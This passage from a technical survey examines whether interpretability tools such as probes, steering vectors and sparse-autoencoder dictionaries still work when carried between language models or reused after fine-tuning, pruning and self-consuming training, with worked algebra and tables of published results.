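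For one kind of probe the two aims coincide. The Fisher discriminant, which Sadeghi and Becker compare with the mean difference, is $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$, where $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of activations within each class. It gives less weight to directions along which examples of the same class vary a lot. An exact, invertible map turns $\Delta\mu$ into $M\Delta\mu$ and $\Sigma$ into $M\Sigma M^\top$, so B's native discriminant is

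$$(M\Sigma M^\top)^{-1} M\Delta\mu = (M^{-1})^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

This is the probe rule applied to A's discriminant.

### The reverse map is not the inverse

When the widths differ, $M$ has no inverse, so experimenters fit $N$ separately with the roles of the models swapped. Even at equal widths, the two regressions aren't inverses of each other unless the fit is perfect, because each one shrinks its predictions toward the average. Suppose each model has one coordinate with a standard deviation of 1, and the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.8. Both regressions then have a slope of 0.8, and a round trip multiplies every activation's distance from the average by 0.64.

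Chen and colleagues train the two maps together to reduce this loss. Their objective adds four errors: the error from A to B, the error from B to A, and the round-trip error starting from each model. They tested this on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have widths of 2,304 and 3,584. Replacing the smaller model's activations with versions mapped to the larger model's space and back raised its next-token loss only from 2.52 to 2.53. Mapping the larger model's activations to the smaller space and back raised its loss from 2.36 to 2.66. This second round trip must lose some information if the larger model uses more than 2,304 dimensions.

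### Dictionaries need both maps

A dictionary takes an activation as input and outputs a reconstruction, so transferring it requires conversion in both directions. Its encoder computes $z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}} h + b_{\text{in}})$, and many decoders add a constant $d$, so that $\hat h = Dz + d$.

To use A's dictionary on B, Chen and colleagues convert B's activation to A's coordinates, apply the dictionary, and convert the reconstruction back. Because both conversions are affine, they merge into the dictionary's own weights:

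$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{in}}N\,h_B + (W_{\text{in}}n + b_{\text{in}})\big), \qquad \hat h_B = MD\,z + (Md + m).$$

The result is an ordinary dictionary for B. Its encoder applies the reverse map to B's activations before encoding them, and its decoder applies the forward map to the decoded output. Each row of $W_{\text{in}}$ is in effect a probe for one latent, and each column of $D$ is the displacement that latent contributes, so the two earlier rules apply to each latent separately. With the map $\operatorname{diag}(2, 0.5)$, a latent whose encoder row and decoder column are both $(1, 1)$ gets the encoder row $(0.5, 2)$ and the decoder column $(2, 0.5)$.

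A carried dictionary is also limited by the maps' errors. Even if it reconstructed A's activations perfectly, its output in B would be $M(Nh_B + n) + m$, which is $h_B$ mapped into A and back. This is why Chen and colleagues penalise round-trip errors. A dictionary carried from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B can vary its reconstruction along at most 2,304 of the larger model's 3,584 dimensions, however many latents it has. Chen and colleagues give this limit as a partial explanation for why carried dictionaries reconstruct worse than native ones.

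The algebra works only if every step before the encoder is affine. Some public dictionaries for GPT-2 first normalise each activation, which isn't affine. Chen and colleagues trained their own dictionaries instead.

### Rotations, affine maps and small networks

A Procrustes map allows only rotations and reflections, which are matrices $Q$ with $Q^\top Q = I$. Between spaces of equal width, the inverse of $Q$ is $Q^\top$, so the probe rule gives $(Q^\top)^\top w = Qw$. The steering rule gives the same result, so one carried vector can serve as both a probe and a steering vector. The best $Q$ comes from the singular value decomposition $Y^\top X = U\Sigma V^\top$, which factors $Y^\top X$ into two rotations and a stretch, $\Sigma$. Dropping the stretch leaves $Q = UV^\top$.

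Restricting the map to a rotation removes the difference between the rules by forbidding unequal stretching, which is a problem if the true map stretches unequally. Suppose again that the true map is $\operatorname{diag}(2, 0.5)$ and that A's two coordinates are uncorrelated and vary equally. The best rotation is then the identity, which leaves $(1, 1)$ unchanged, 31° from the correct steering vector and 31° from the correct probe.

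Whether the restriction makes a map perform worse in practice depends on the measure. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of map between small language models, each trained on only one of nine languages. For each pair of languages, they fitted maps on 80% of about 5,000 pairs of translated sentences. They then mapped the activation for each remaining sentence into the other model and checked whether the activation with the highest cosine similarity belonged to the sentence's translation. A harder version added the training sentences as wrong answers.

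| Map | Translation found | Translation found, harder test | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (identity) | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.258 |
| Rotation (Procrustes) | 88.7% | 77.5% | 0.689 |
| Affine | 81.4% | 66.3% | 0.439 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 80.9% | 64.3% | 0.456 |

The 0.2% shows that the models had incompatible coordinates, despite having the same architecture. The affine map predicted the target's activations much more accurately than the rotation, but it found fewer translations. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the affine map lowers the squared error by stretching directions unequally, which distorts the angles that the retrieval test depends on. A rotation preserves angles. Overfitting may also contribute, since the affine map has more free parameters and lost more accuracy on the harder test.

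They also tested whether the target model could use the rotated activations. They ran the English model on a prompt such as "The capital of France is", took the activation at the country's name, rotated it, and inserted it at several layers of the German model as it processed the same sentence about a different country. In 85% of 870 trials, the German model assigned a higher probability to the capital of the English prompt's country. Inserting the German model's own activation for that country had this effect in 98% of trials, and inserting random activations did in about half. The affine map performed worse than the rotation.

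This is good evidence that the rotation carries usable information, but the 85% probably overstates how well it works. A rise in probability doesn't mean that the German model would have named the other capital, and Zhou and colleagues chose the first layer of the intervention partly by how well the rotation worked there.

The ranking may not apply to other models or tools. These models shared an architecture and a size, which favours a rotation, and the maps were between averages over whole sentences. Direction matters most for a steering vector, so retrieval by angle may be the more relevant test. Squared error matters more for a dictionary, which has to reconstruct the activation.

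### The transferability hypothesis

No fitting procedure can succeed unless the two models' activations are in fact related in a simple way. The *linear representation transferability hypothesis* of Bello and colleagues states a condition for this. If two models share a tokenizer and their training data, then there is a layer in each model and an affine map between those layers such that

$$h_B(x) \approx M h_A(x) + m$$

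for every input $x$ from data with the same coverage as the training data.

Their argument assumes a universal set of features, whose directions form the columns of a matrix $W$ in a space with more dimensions than either model. An input $x$ activates these features with strengths $a(x)$, and each model stores a compressed version of the result:

$$h_A = P_A W a(x) + b_A, \qquad h_B = P_B W a(x) + b_B.$$

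We can then map from model A to model B by undoing A's compression and applying B's. This gives $M = P_B P_A^{+}$, where $P_A^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $P_A$, the nearest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has. The argument requires both models to activate the same features with the same strengths, which is why Bello and colleagues match layers at similar relative depths.

The hypothesis also requires that A's compression keep everything that B uses. Suppose the universal space has separate dimensions for harm, French and sarcasm. If A is a small model that stores only harm and French, and B is a large model that stores all three, no matrix can recover sarcasm from A's activations. An affine map may still carry a refusal direction well, so the hypothesis can hold for a particular tool even if it fails for the whole space.

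Bello and colleagues support the framework with existing dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They fitted a linear map from the larger model's 16,384 decoder directions to the smaller model's, pairing latents by their position. The total error was about 114, which they consider small. But if every decoder direction has length one, as dictionary training normally requires, the smaller model's directions have a total size of $\sqrt{16{,}384} = 128$, and an error of 114 leaves 79% of the squared size unexplained. A regression with 3,584 inputs and 16,384 cases would explain about 22% of the squared size by chance, leaving an error of about 113.

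By this calculation, two unrelated sets of directions would produce the same result. Random matrices did much worse in the comparison by Bello and colleagues, but that is informative only if the rows of those matrices also had length one. Failing this test wouldn't refute the hypothesis either, because there is no particular reason for latents at the same position in two lists to correspond. Bello and colleagues provide better evidence in their experiments steering one Gemma model with a vector from another.

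The conditions on tokenizers and training data may be stricter than necessary. Armstrong et al. and Sadeghi and Becker each transferred tools between model families that meet neither condition.

### Coverage

Even if a suitable affine map exists, ridge regression may not find the part of it that a tool needs. For example, arithmetic problems alone provide little information about how either model represents harmful requests. Armstrong and colleagues formalize this as a proposition about tools built from mean differences.

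They assume that the target's activations satisfy $h_B = T h_A + t + \varepsilon$ for some true matrix $T$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ averages zero and is independent of $h_A$. This must hold both on the prompts used to fit the map and on those that define the tool. If the source's tool is $\delta$, the target's native tool is then $T\delta$ on average. Substituting the assumption into the ridge solution gives an average carried tool of

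$$TS\delta, \qquad \text{where} \quad S = X^\top X\,(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

The matrix $S$ describes what the ridge penalty does to the tool. Consider a direction along which the fitting data vary independently of all the others, and let $s$ be the sum of the squared, centred activations along it. $S$ multiplies the tool's component in that direction by $s/(s+\lambda)$. This factor is near 1 where the data vary a lot and near 0 where they hardly vary. The *coverage score* is the share of the tool's length that remains:

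$$c = \frac{\|S\delta\|}{\|\delta\|}.$$

Suppose two axes have sums of squares 100 and 1, and the penalty is 10. A tool on the first axis has $c = 100/110 = 0.91$, and a tool on the second has $c = 1/11 = 0.09$. A tool halfway between the axes has $c = 0.65$, and it turns by 39° toward the well-covered first axis because it loses far more of its second component than of its first.

The proposition limits how far the average carried tool can turn away from the average native one:

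$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\|T\|\,\|\delta\|}{\|T\delta\|}.$$

Here $\|T\|$ is the largest factor by which $T$ stretches any vector, so $\kappa$ is 1 if $T$ stretches the tool by that factor and larger if it stretches the tool less. The proof starts with the part of the tool that ridge regression removes, $(I-S)\delta$. Its length is at most $\|\delta\|\sqrt{1-c^2}$, because $s^2 + \lambda^2 \le (s+\lambda)^2$ along every axis. $T$ stretches this part by a factor of at most $\|T\|$, and dividing by the length of the native tool gives the bound. For the tool halfway between the axes, if $T$ is the identity, the bound allows a turn of up to 50°, and the actual turn is 39°.

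The bound becomes useless when $\kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}$ reaches 1. If $T = \operatorname{diag}(2, 0.5)$, a tool on the second axis has $\kappa = 4$, so the bound is useful only if coverage $c$ exceeds about 0.97.

For the refusal direction, Armstrong and colleagues measured an average coverage of 0.46 with a map fitted on school mathematics, 0.88 with one fitted on varied questions, and 0.995 with one fitted on those questions plus unlabelled harmful and harmless prompts. With $\kappa = 1$, these values would limit the angle to 63°, 28° and 6°. The term $\lambda\,\delta^\top(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta$ also bounds the error, and adding prompts can never increase it if $\lambda$ is fixed. This guarantee holds only approximately in their experiments because they choose a new $\lambda$ for every map.

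The proposition concerns averages over the noise, so it leaves out one reason why low coverage is harmful. On average, the tool on the second axis keeps its direction and shrinks to 9% of its length. Rescaling would restore the length but also enlarge the random error caused by the noise. If $T$ is the identity and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, each coordinate of a carried tool contains a random error of about 0.09, which is a tenth of the first tool's carried length and as large as the second's.

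Computing $c$ requires no target labels, and $c$ hardly depends on the target, since B's activations affect it only through the choice of $\lambda$. It can therefore show that a map needs different prompts, but not which of two target models will suit a tool better. That depends on $\kappa$ and on how closely the models fit the linear assumption.

Armstrong and colleagues checked this assumption in two ways. Halfway through the models, a flexible nonlinear map explained only slightly more of the target's variation than a linear one (0.50 compared with 0.45). They also fitted a separate linear map around each test prompt, using its 400 nearest neighbours. If the relationship were strongly curved, these local maps should have predicted better than a single global one, but their error was slightly higher (0.285 compared with 0.273).

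Both checks used ordinary questions, so they don't establish that the relationship stays linear on harmful instructions, where the refusal direction operates. They also don't test the proposition's assumption that the unexplained variation, about half of the target's total, is noise unrelated to the source's activations. If the target represents harm partly in a way that the source's activations can't predict, the native tool contains a component that increasing coverage can't recover.

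## Applying a dictionary unchanged to an altered model

A fine-tuned or compressed model starts out with the original model's coordinates, so the original's dictionary may still work without a map between the two models. However, reusing a dictionary is a stricter test than reusing a probe.

### From base model to chat model

The experiment that later studies build on dates from July 2024. A group of interpretability researchers took three models, Mistral-7B, Qwen1.5-0.5B and Gemma v1 2B, and trained one dictionary on the base version of each and another on the chat version. All the dictionaries read the residual stream at a middle layer and learned from the Pile, a large collection of general text. The researchers then applied each dictionary to both versions, using 50,000 to 100,000 tokens from the Pile. They left out a small number of tokens with abnormally large activations. These are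 the results for Mistral-7B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents:

| Dictionary | Model | Active latents | Loss, without → with dictionary | Loss recovered | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 95 | 1.51 → 1.63 | 98.71% | 68.1% |
| Chat | Base | 72 | 1.51 → 1.79 | 96.82% | 52.6% |
| Chat | Chat | 101 | 1.70 → 1.78 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| Base | Chat | 126 | 1.70 → 1.80 | 98.85% | 60.9% |

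Setting the chat model's activations to zero raises its loss to 10.37, so the base dictionary recovers (10.37 − 1.80) / (10.37 − 1.70) = 98.85% of the loss. The native dictionary recovers 99.01%. The raw increases in loss are also close, at 0.10 for the base dictionary and 0.08 for the native one. But the base dictionary explains eight percentage points less variance, even though it activates 25 more latents per token, which would normally improve reconstruction.

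Transfer in the other direction was worse. The chat dictionary raised the base model's loss by 0.28, more than twice as much as the base model's own dictionary did.

A later test on Gemma-2-9B found a similar mismatch between loss and explained variance. The researchers had the chat model write 1,024 answers and inserted dictionaries trained on the base model. The loss rose little, and only slightly more than with dictionaries trained on the chat model, but the gap in explained variance was clearer. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features, and adds some chat-specific features that have little influence on next-token prediction. A base dictionary that missed those new features would explain less variance but hardly affect the loss.

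This hypothesis also fits the Mistral figures. But a feature can have little effect on the average loss and a large effect on behaviour. Suppose a dictionary halves the probability of the token that opens a refusal and leaves the other 199 tokens of the answer unaffected. The average loss rises by $\ln 2/200$, or about 0.0035, which is too small to show in the table above.

A worse reconstruction can even produce a lower loss, as it did for Qwen. The base dictionary explained 59.2% of the variance and raised the chat model's loss by 0.24, while the native one explained 76.1% and raised it by 0.43. Fine-tuning had made the chat model worse at predicting the Pile, with a loss of 2.99 compared with 2.29 for the base model. A dictionary that fails to reproduce the effects of fine-tuning might therefore push the model back toward the base model's better predictions.

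The results on users' instructions, which chat models don't learn to predict, support the same conclusion. On these instructions, the base dictionary reduced Qwen's loss from 4.20 to 3.69, a "recovery" of 104%, while the native dictionary raised it to 6.55.

The chat model's own answers are a more relevant test. On Mistral's answers to about 50 instructions, the base dictionary raised the loss from 0.16 to 0.49, and the native one raised it to 0.46. The probability that the model typically gives the next token therefore fell from 85% to 61% with the base dictionary and 63% with the native one. The base dictionary nearly matches the native one, but both make the model's predictions considerably worse, probably because both were trained on general text.

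### Abnormally large activations

The tokens the researchers left out made up only about 0.2% of the total. Most were the marker that opens each text, newlines, or other tokens near the beginning. The base dictionary reconstructs them so badly in the chat model that including them reduces its explained variance from 60.9% to 32.2% on Mistral and from 59.2% to −160.2% on Qwen. Their poor reconstruction also worsens predictions for other tokens, and on Qwen the increase in loss grows from 0.24 to 0.70 when they are included.

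Every text begins with one of these tokens, so anyone who inserts the dictionary into a running model has to deal with them. One option is to leave the activations at those positions alone. Another is to adapt the dictionary. The researchers continued training Mistral's base dictionary on 5 million tokens from the chat model, compared with the 800 million they had used to train a dictionary from scratch. With all tokens included, the results on the chat model were:

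| Dictionary | Active latents | Increase in loss | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, unchanged | 170 | 0.14 | 32.2% |
| Base, fine-tuned | 86 | 0.11 | 65.4% |
| Chat, from scratch | 101 | 0.08 | 69.4% |

Fine-tuning the dictionary recovered most of the lost quality with less than 1% of the data. On Qwen, 2.5 million tokens were enough to bring the increase in loss slightly below that of the native dictionary. The researchers did not check whether the adapted latents were as easy to interpret as those of a new dictionary.

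### When fine-tuning moves the model too far

Transfer clearly failed in both directions for Gemma v1 2B. The base dictionary raised the chat model's loss from 3.13 to 10.12 and had an explained variance of −1,499%, while the chat model's own dictionary raised the loss by only 0.06. The chat dictionary activated 6,928 latents per token on the base model and raised its loss to 98.30. Deleting the activations would have raised it only to 12.45.

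The researchers attribute the failure to the distance between the two versions' weights, which was unusually large compared with other pairs of base and fine-tuned models. This is plausible, but one failed pair isn't enough to establish it. Small size doesn't explain the failure, since dictionaries transfer for Qwen1.5-0.5B, which is smaller. Something common to all Gemma models doesn't explain it either, since dictionaries for Gemma 2 also transfer.

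Another group tested public dictionaries for base models on more specialised fine-tunes: a version of Mistral-7B trained on mathematics and a version of the Gemma v1 2B chat model trained further on Python code. The Mistral dictionary raised the mathematics model's loss by only 0.16 and explained 58% of the variance. The Gemma dictionary raised the Python model's loss by 4.21, compared with 0.51 for the Gemma base model.

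This group also compared the activations before applying the dictionaries. On the same text, the cosine similarity between the base and fine-tuned activations was close to 1 for Mistral but averaged only 0.66 for Gemma. This comparison needs no native dictionary and takes little computation, so it could give early warning of poor transfer, although two pairs of models are too few to set a threshold. The group used only general text, so their results don't show how well the Mistral dictionary handles the mathematics that its model was fine-tuned for.

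### Changes of text and depth

Applying a base model's dictionary to a chat model usually means changing both the model and the text. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tests these changes one at a time. It uses six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with dictionaries trained on 2 billion tokens of general text at about 35%, 55% and 75% of each base model's depth.

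On the base model, moving from general text to conversations increased the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model on the same conversations added another 2% to 3%. Native dictionaries did about 9% better than the transferred ones. Galichin and colleagues do not say whether these figures are percentage points or relative changes, but either way most of the increase in unexplained variance came from the change of text. A base dictionary trained partly on conversations might therefore have transferred better.

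The Qwen2.5 dictionaries hardly deteriorated, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data. They trained their native dictionaries on only 0.5 billion tokens, so the advantage of a native dictionary could exceed 9% with equal training.

Depth seems to matter as well. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which starts with a row of masked positions and fills them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. At layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, the base dictionary did almost exactly as well in the instruction-tuned version as a native one. At layer 27, the deepest, it raised the loss much more than the native dictionary did, both on general text and on the model's own answers.

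Wang and colleagues conclude that the base dictionary lacks directions that the tuned model uses to follow instructions. The failure occurred at one layer of one model and may have nothing to do with diffusion. The 2024 experiment used only middle layers, and Galichin and colleagues stopped at about 75% of the model's depth, so neither could have detected a similar failure just before the output of an ordinary model.

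### Pruned models

Pruning compresses a model by setting some of its weights to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the smallest products. Neither method retrains the model, so the remaining weights keep their values.

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, used Wanda to remove half the weights in the attention modules and feed-forward networks of Gemma-2-2B. They compared the public Gemma Scope dictionary for the intact model with one trained on the pruned model. For the residual stream at layer 12, the Gemma Scope dictionary explained slightly less of the variance than the new one (86.7% compared with 88.3%) but raised the loss by less (0.11 compared with 0.17).

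They also pruned a quarter of the old dictionary's own weights, which hardly changed either figure, and recommend this as a low-compute substitute for training a new dictionary. But the old dictionary worked just as well before pruning, so the only possible benefit is a smaller dictionary.

The study's most useful evidence for interpretability comes from RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about something, such as the country a city is in, without altering others. In the residual stream, the new dictionary scored higher on three attributes of cities (0.58 to 0.67, against 0.57 to 0.60 for the old one), and the old dictionary scored higher on three attributes of Nobel laureates (0.78 to 0.87, against 0.63 to 0.80 for the new one). The old dictionary evidently still contains latents that control specific facts in the pruned model.

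Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, pruned models by varying amounts and measured how well public dictionaries reconstructed the pruned models' activations. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 1B. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 100 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a uniform choice among 100 tokens.

| Pruning | Perplexity | Unexplained variance | Active latents |
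|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 1.1% | 11.4 |
| Magnitude, 30% | 333 | 2.4% | 10.0 |
| Wanda, 30% | 822 | 1.6% | 10.4 |
| Wanda, 50% | 34,020 | 2.4% | 11.0 |
| Magnitude, 50% | over 1,000,000 | 7.7% | 4.5 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that people who prune with Wanda can keep their existing dictionaries, at least at moderate levels of pruning. They call the result at 50% pruning remarkable because the dictionary still explains 97.6% of the variance. But the pruned model has a perplexity of 34,020, which means it has practically stopped working, and the reconstruction score does not reflect this. At 30% pruning, the dictionary fits the Wanda model better than the magnitude-pruned model, although magnitude pruning did less harm to the predictions.

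A likely reason is that a few directions account for nearly all the variance at this layer, since the dictionary explains 98.9% of it in the intact model with only 11 active latents. Pruning can preserve those directions and still ruin the small components that the model's predictions depend on.

Gemma 2 2B provides better support for keeping the old dictionary. Removing 30% of its weights with Wanda raised its perplexity from 410 to 489 and the unexplained variance from 26.7% to 28.3%, so both the model and the fit changed only a little. (Borobia and colleagues consider the intact model's perplexity anomalously high, probably because of the length of the test passages.)

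Quantisation, the other common way to compress a model, stores the weights at lower precision. Gupte and colleagues leave it to future work. In one check on Gemma 2, switching both the model and its dictionaries from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers made a negligible difference. But quantised models often use 8 or even 4 bits per weight, and such coarse rounding could have a much larger effect.

### A stale dictionary or a changed representation

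A dictionary's reconstruction can get worse after a model update for two reasons. The activations may have moved to directions that the dictionary doesn't use, which training the dictionary further would fix. Or they may have become harder to describe with a few latents, in which case no amount of training would restore the original quality.

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, separate these with a simplified dictionary that keeps $k$ directions and discards everything else. Let $\Sigma_t$ be the covariance of the activations after update $t$, $P_0$ the projection onto the directions that the original dictionary keeps, and $P_t$ the projection onto the best $k$ directions for the updated model. The cost of using the old dictionary is the difference between the two reconstruction errors:

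$$S_t = \operatorname{tr}[(I-P_0)\Sigma_t] - \operatorname{tr}[(I-P_t)\Sigma_t].$$

Suppose the activations have two coordinates with variances of 4 and 1, and the dictionary can keep only one direction. It keeps the first coordinate, which leaves an error of 1. If an update rotates the activations by 30°, the old dictionary's error rises to 1.75. Retraining brings it back to 1, so 0.75 of the error comes from using an outdated dictionary. If the update instead changes the variances to 3 and 2, the error rises to 2 and retraining doesn't help, because the old direction is still the best one.

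Gupte and colleagues applied this comparison to models trained on their own output. Starting from Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, they trained five successive generations, each only on text generated by the previous one. A control series had the same amount of training on real text. By the fifth generation, perplexity on real text was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma.

At each generation they applied the original dictionary both unchanged and after fine-tuning. The unchanged dictionary deteriorated steadily in Pythia, and the widest of the three tested deteriorated most. In Gemma the effect was small at layer 5, moderate at layer 12 and large at layer 19. Fine-tuning removed most of the reconstruction gap between the synthetic and control series in both models, so most of that gap came from the dictionary being out of date.

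The latents did not always recover when the reconstruction did. Gupte and colleagues tested them by training probes on the latents' activity instead of on the activations. In Pythia, probes that could use only the best one, two or five latents still did worse than in the control series after fine-tuning. Probes that could use every latent did about as well as in the control, so the information was still there but spread over more latents.

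The labels on a dictionary's latents can become wrong without any loss of reconstruction. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for harm and another for French, each +1 or −1. If both latents are rotated by 45° within their plane, the new pair reconstructs activations just as well, and a probe that uses both can still recover harm. But one of the new latents measures the sum of harm and French, so it gives the same score to a harmful English prompt and a harmless French one. Labeling it "harm" or "French" would be wrong.

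Gemma showed no consistent loss of this kind after fine-tuning, so the Pythia result may not apply to larger models. Gupte and colleagues trained each series only once, and did not train new dictionaries from scratch on the later generations. The spreading in Pythia could therefore come from how the old dictionary adapted, and a new one might have concentrated the information again. All their scores are relative to the control series, so they don't show how well a dictionary works after ordinary continued training.

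### Whether a latent keeps its meaning

A dictionary usually still reconstructs activations well after instruction tuning, and it can do so after specialised fine-tuning or moderate pruning with Wanda. Reconstruction fails when the activations change a lot, as in Gemma v1 2B, and the risk seems to grow in layers closer to the output. The labels on the latents may no longer apply even when reconstruction is good, as McCann's experiment with the Pythia copies showed.

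Galichin and colleagues compared which latents of a base model's dictionary were active in the base model and in its chat version. They ran each pair of models on the same general text and selected the tokens for which the cosine between the two activations was below 0.9, which was 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. The dictionary activates exactly 100 latents for every token. On the selected tokens, the latents active in both models made up 10% to 50% of those active in either, so only about 18 to 67 of the 100 were the same.

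Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, and argue that fine-tuning reuses existing features in new contexts instead of creating new ones. They support this by showing that the dictionary's error on a chat activation is only 0.3 to 0.7 times the error from substituting the base model's activation. This result is weaker evidence than it appears, because a dictionary can get a low ratio without capturing anything specific to the chat model. When two vectors of equal length have a cosine below 0.9, the squared distance between them is more than 20% of their squared length. A dictionary whose squared error is 10% of the squared length would therefore get a ratio below 0.5 on any such token.

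The change in active latents also has two possible explanations. A latent labelled "dangerous request" might become active on more prompts because the chat model represents more of them as dangerous. Its label would then still be correct, and the change would be a useful finding about fine-tuning. Alternatively, the latent might now respond to something else, such as the polite tone of an apology, and its label would be misleading. Counting shared latents does not show which explanation is right. It would also help to measure how much the active set changes when an activation moves the same distance for an unrelated reason, since the weakest of the 100 latents may change easily.

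The difference matters for safety in the case of refusal. For the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, Galichin and colleagues separately listed the 64 latents whose activity rose most from harmless to harmful instructions. Only five latents were on both lists. An auditor who used the base model to pick harm-related latents would have missed most of those that respond to harm in the chat model. But some of the difference may come from the prompts. The chat model received each instruction in its usual chat format and the base model received it followed by a line break, so the researchers read the activations at different tokens.

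The group that studied the mathematics and Python models came closer to testing directly whether latents keep their meaning. For a sample of about 1,000 latents, they correlated each latent's activity in the base and fine-tuned models over the same text. The average correlation was 0.96 for Mistral, so on general text those latents were active in almost the same places as before, and their labels should still apply. For Gemma the average was only 0.39, though about 10% of the latents had correlations above 0.8. A dictionary that fails as a whole may therefore still contain some usable latents, although the group warns that these high correlations could be noise.

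Comparing separately trained dictionaries is a less reliable way to learn which features survive. Borobia and colleagues trained dictionaries on intact and pruned models and counted the latents that were each other's nearest match and had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. After 30% magnitude pruning, 52% of Gemma 3's latents had a match. Two dictionaries trained on the same model with different random seeds matched on less than 4% of their latents. They take this contrast as evidence that they are measuring real effects of pruning.

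But a dictionary for a pruned model should not resemble the original dictionary more than a second dictionary for the intact model does. It probably does because it had the same seed as the original, the problem that Paulo and Belrose suspected in Gemma Scope. A shared seed could also explain the pruning study's main finding, that rare latents survive pruning better than common ones (76% compared with 15% in the same condition). A rarely active latent gets few updates during training, so two copies may match because neither has moved far from their shared starting point.

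An auditor could check a latent's old label directly by collecting the passages on which the latent is most active in the altered model and testing whether the label still predicts them. This doesn't require a new dictionary, and it is necessary only for the latents that the audit relies on.

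## Applying probes and steering vectors unchanged after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can degrade a dictionary's reconstructions and still leave a probe accurate, because a probe or a steering vector uses only one direction. In experiments so far, probes from a base model have usually worked on models fine-tuned from it. Steering vectors have worked for some behaviours but not others.

### One probe on eight successors

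Tsatsos tested this with four base models, each of which has two successors: a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from it and a chat model that the base model's developer made by instruction tuning. Tsatsos used XSTest to train a probe for unsafe requests on each base model, then applied the probe unchanged to both successors. The averages and spreads for rescaling each coordinate also came from the base model. All the models received the prompts without chat formatting, so that base and successor processed identical tokens.

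XSTest has 18 types of prompt, and a probe could do well by learning the vocabulary of each type. Tsatsos merged the types into eight groups, keeping safe prompts together with the unsafe prompts that share their alarming words. Tsatsos trained each probe and chose its layer using seven groups, then tested the probe on the eighth. The table gives the average AUC over the eight rounds. The last column is the angle between the two models' safety directions, which run from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one.

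| Successor | Base probe on base model | Base probe on successor | Successor's own probe | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distilled | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, chat | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
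| Qwen2.5-14B, chat | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |
| Qwen2.5-32B, chat | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

Moving the probe to a successor changed its AUC by between −0.011 and +0.027. Most of these changes are smaller than their uncertainty. For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval runs from −0.045 to +0.039, and it should be wider because any two rounds share six of their seven training groups. There is no clear loss, but a small one is possible.

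Tsatsos then tested the probes on 2,474 prompts from other sources: 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic prompts from OR-Bench, and 500 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. On the two OR-Bench groups, changes in AUC ranged from −0.015 to +0.053, and all four chat models showed gains.

The transferred probes look less good next to native ones. On XSTest, the successor's own probe did better in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033, so the base probe retained 92% to 98% of the above-chance AUC. On OR-Bench, the largest gain from transfer was on the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B, where the base probe rose from 0.702 to 0.755. But that model's own probe reached 0.815, which puts the retained share at only 81%. For Llama's chat version it was 77%. (On the chat version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base probe actually beat the native one, 0.763 to 0.735.)

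The two comparisons disagree because unsafe prompts are easier to separate in the successors. On XSTest, every successor's own probe beat the base model's. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports a similar result for probes that detect true statements in OLMo-3, an openly available model family. At every number of training labels, these probes made fewer errors on the post-trained versions than on the base model. A probe can therefore keep its AUC after a model update but fall behind what a new probe would achieve, and an auditor who checks only for a drop in AUC would miss the gap.

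### Why a rotated direction still works

A turn of 35° sounds like a lot for a fixed classifier to absorb. Tsatsos worked out how much it should cost in a simple case. Suppose that a probe's scores for safe and unsafe prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, and let $d'$ be the distance between their centres in units of that width. Then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

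where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose also that in activation space each class forms a round cloud, equally wide in every direction. If the line between the clouds' centres turns by an angle $\theta$ away from the probe's direction, the distance between the centres along that direction shrinks by a factor of $\cos\theta$. The clouds are as wide as before, so the probe keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation that a new probe would get. At 30° this is 87%.

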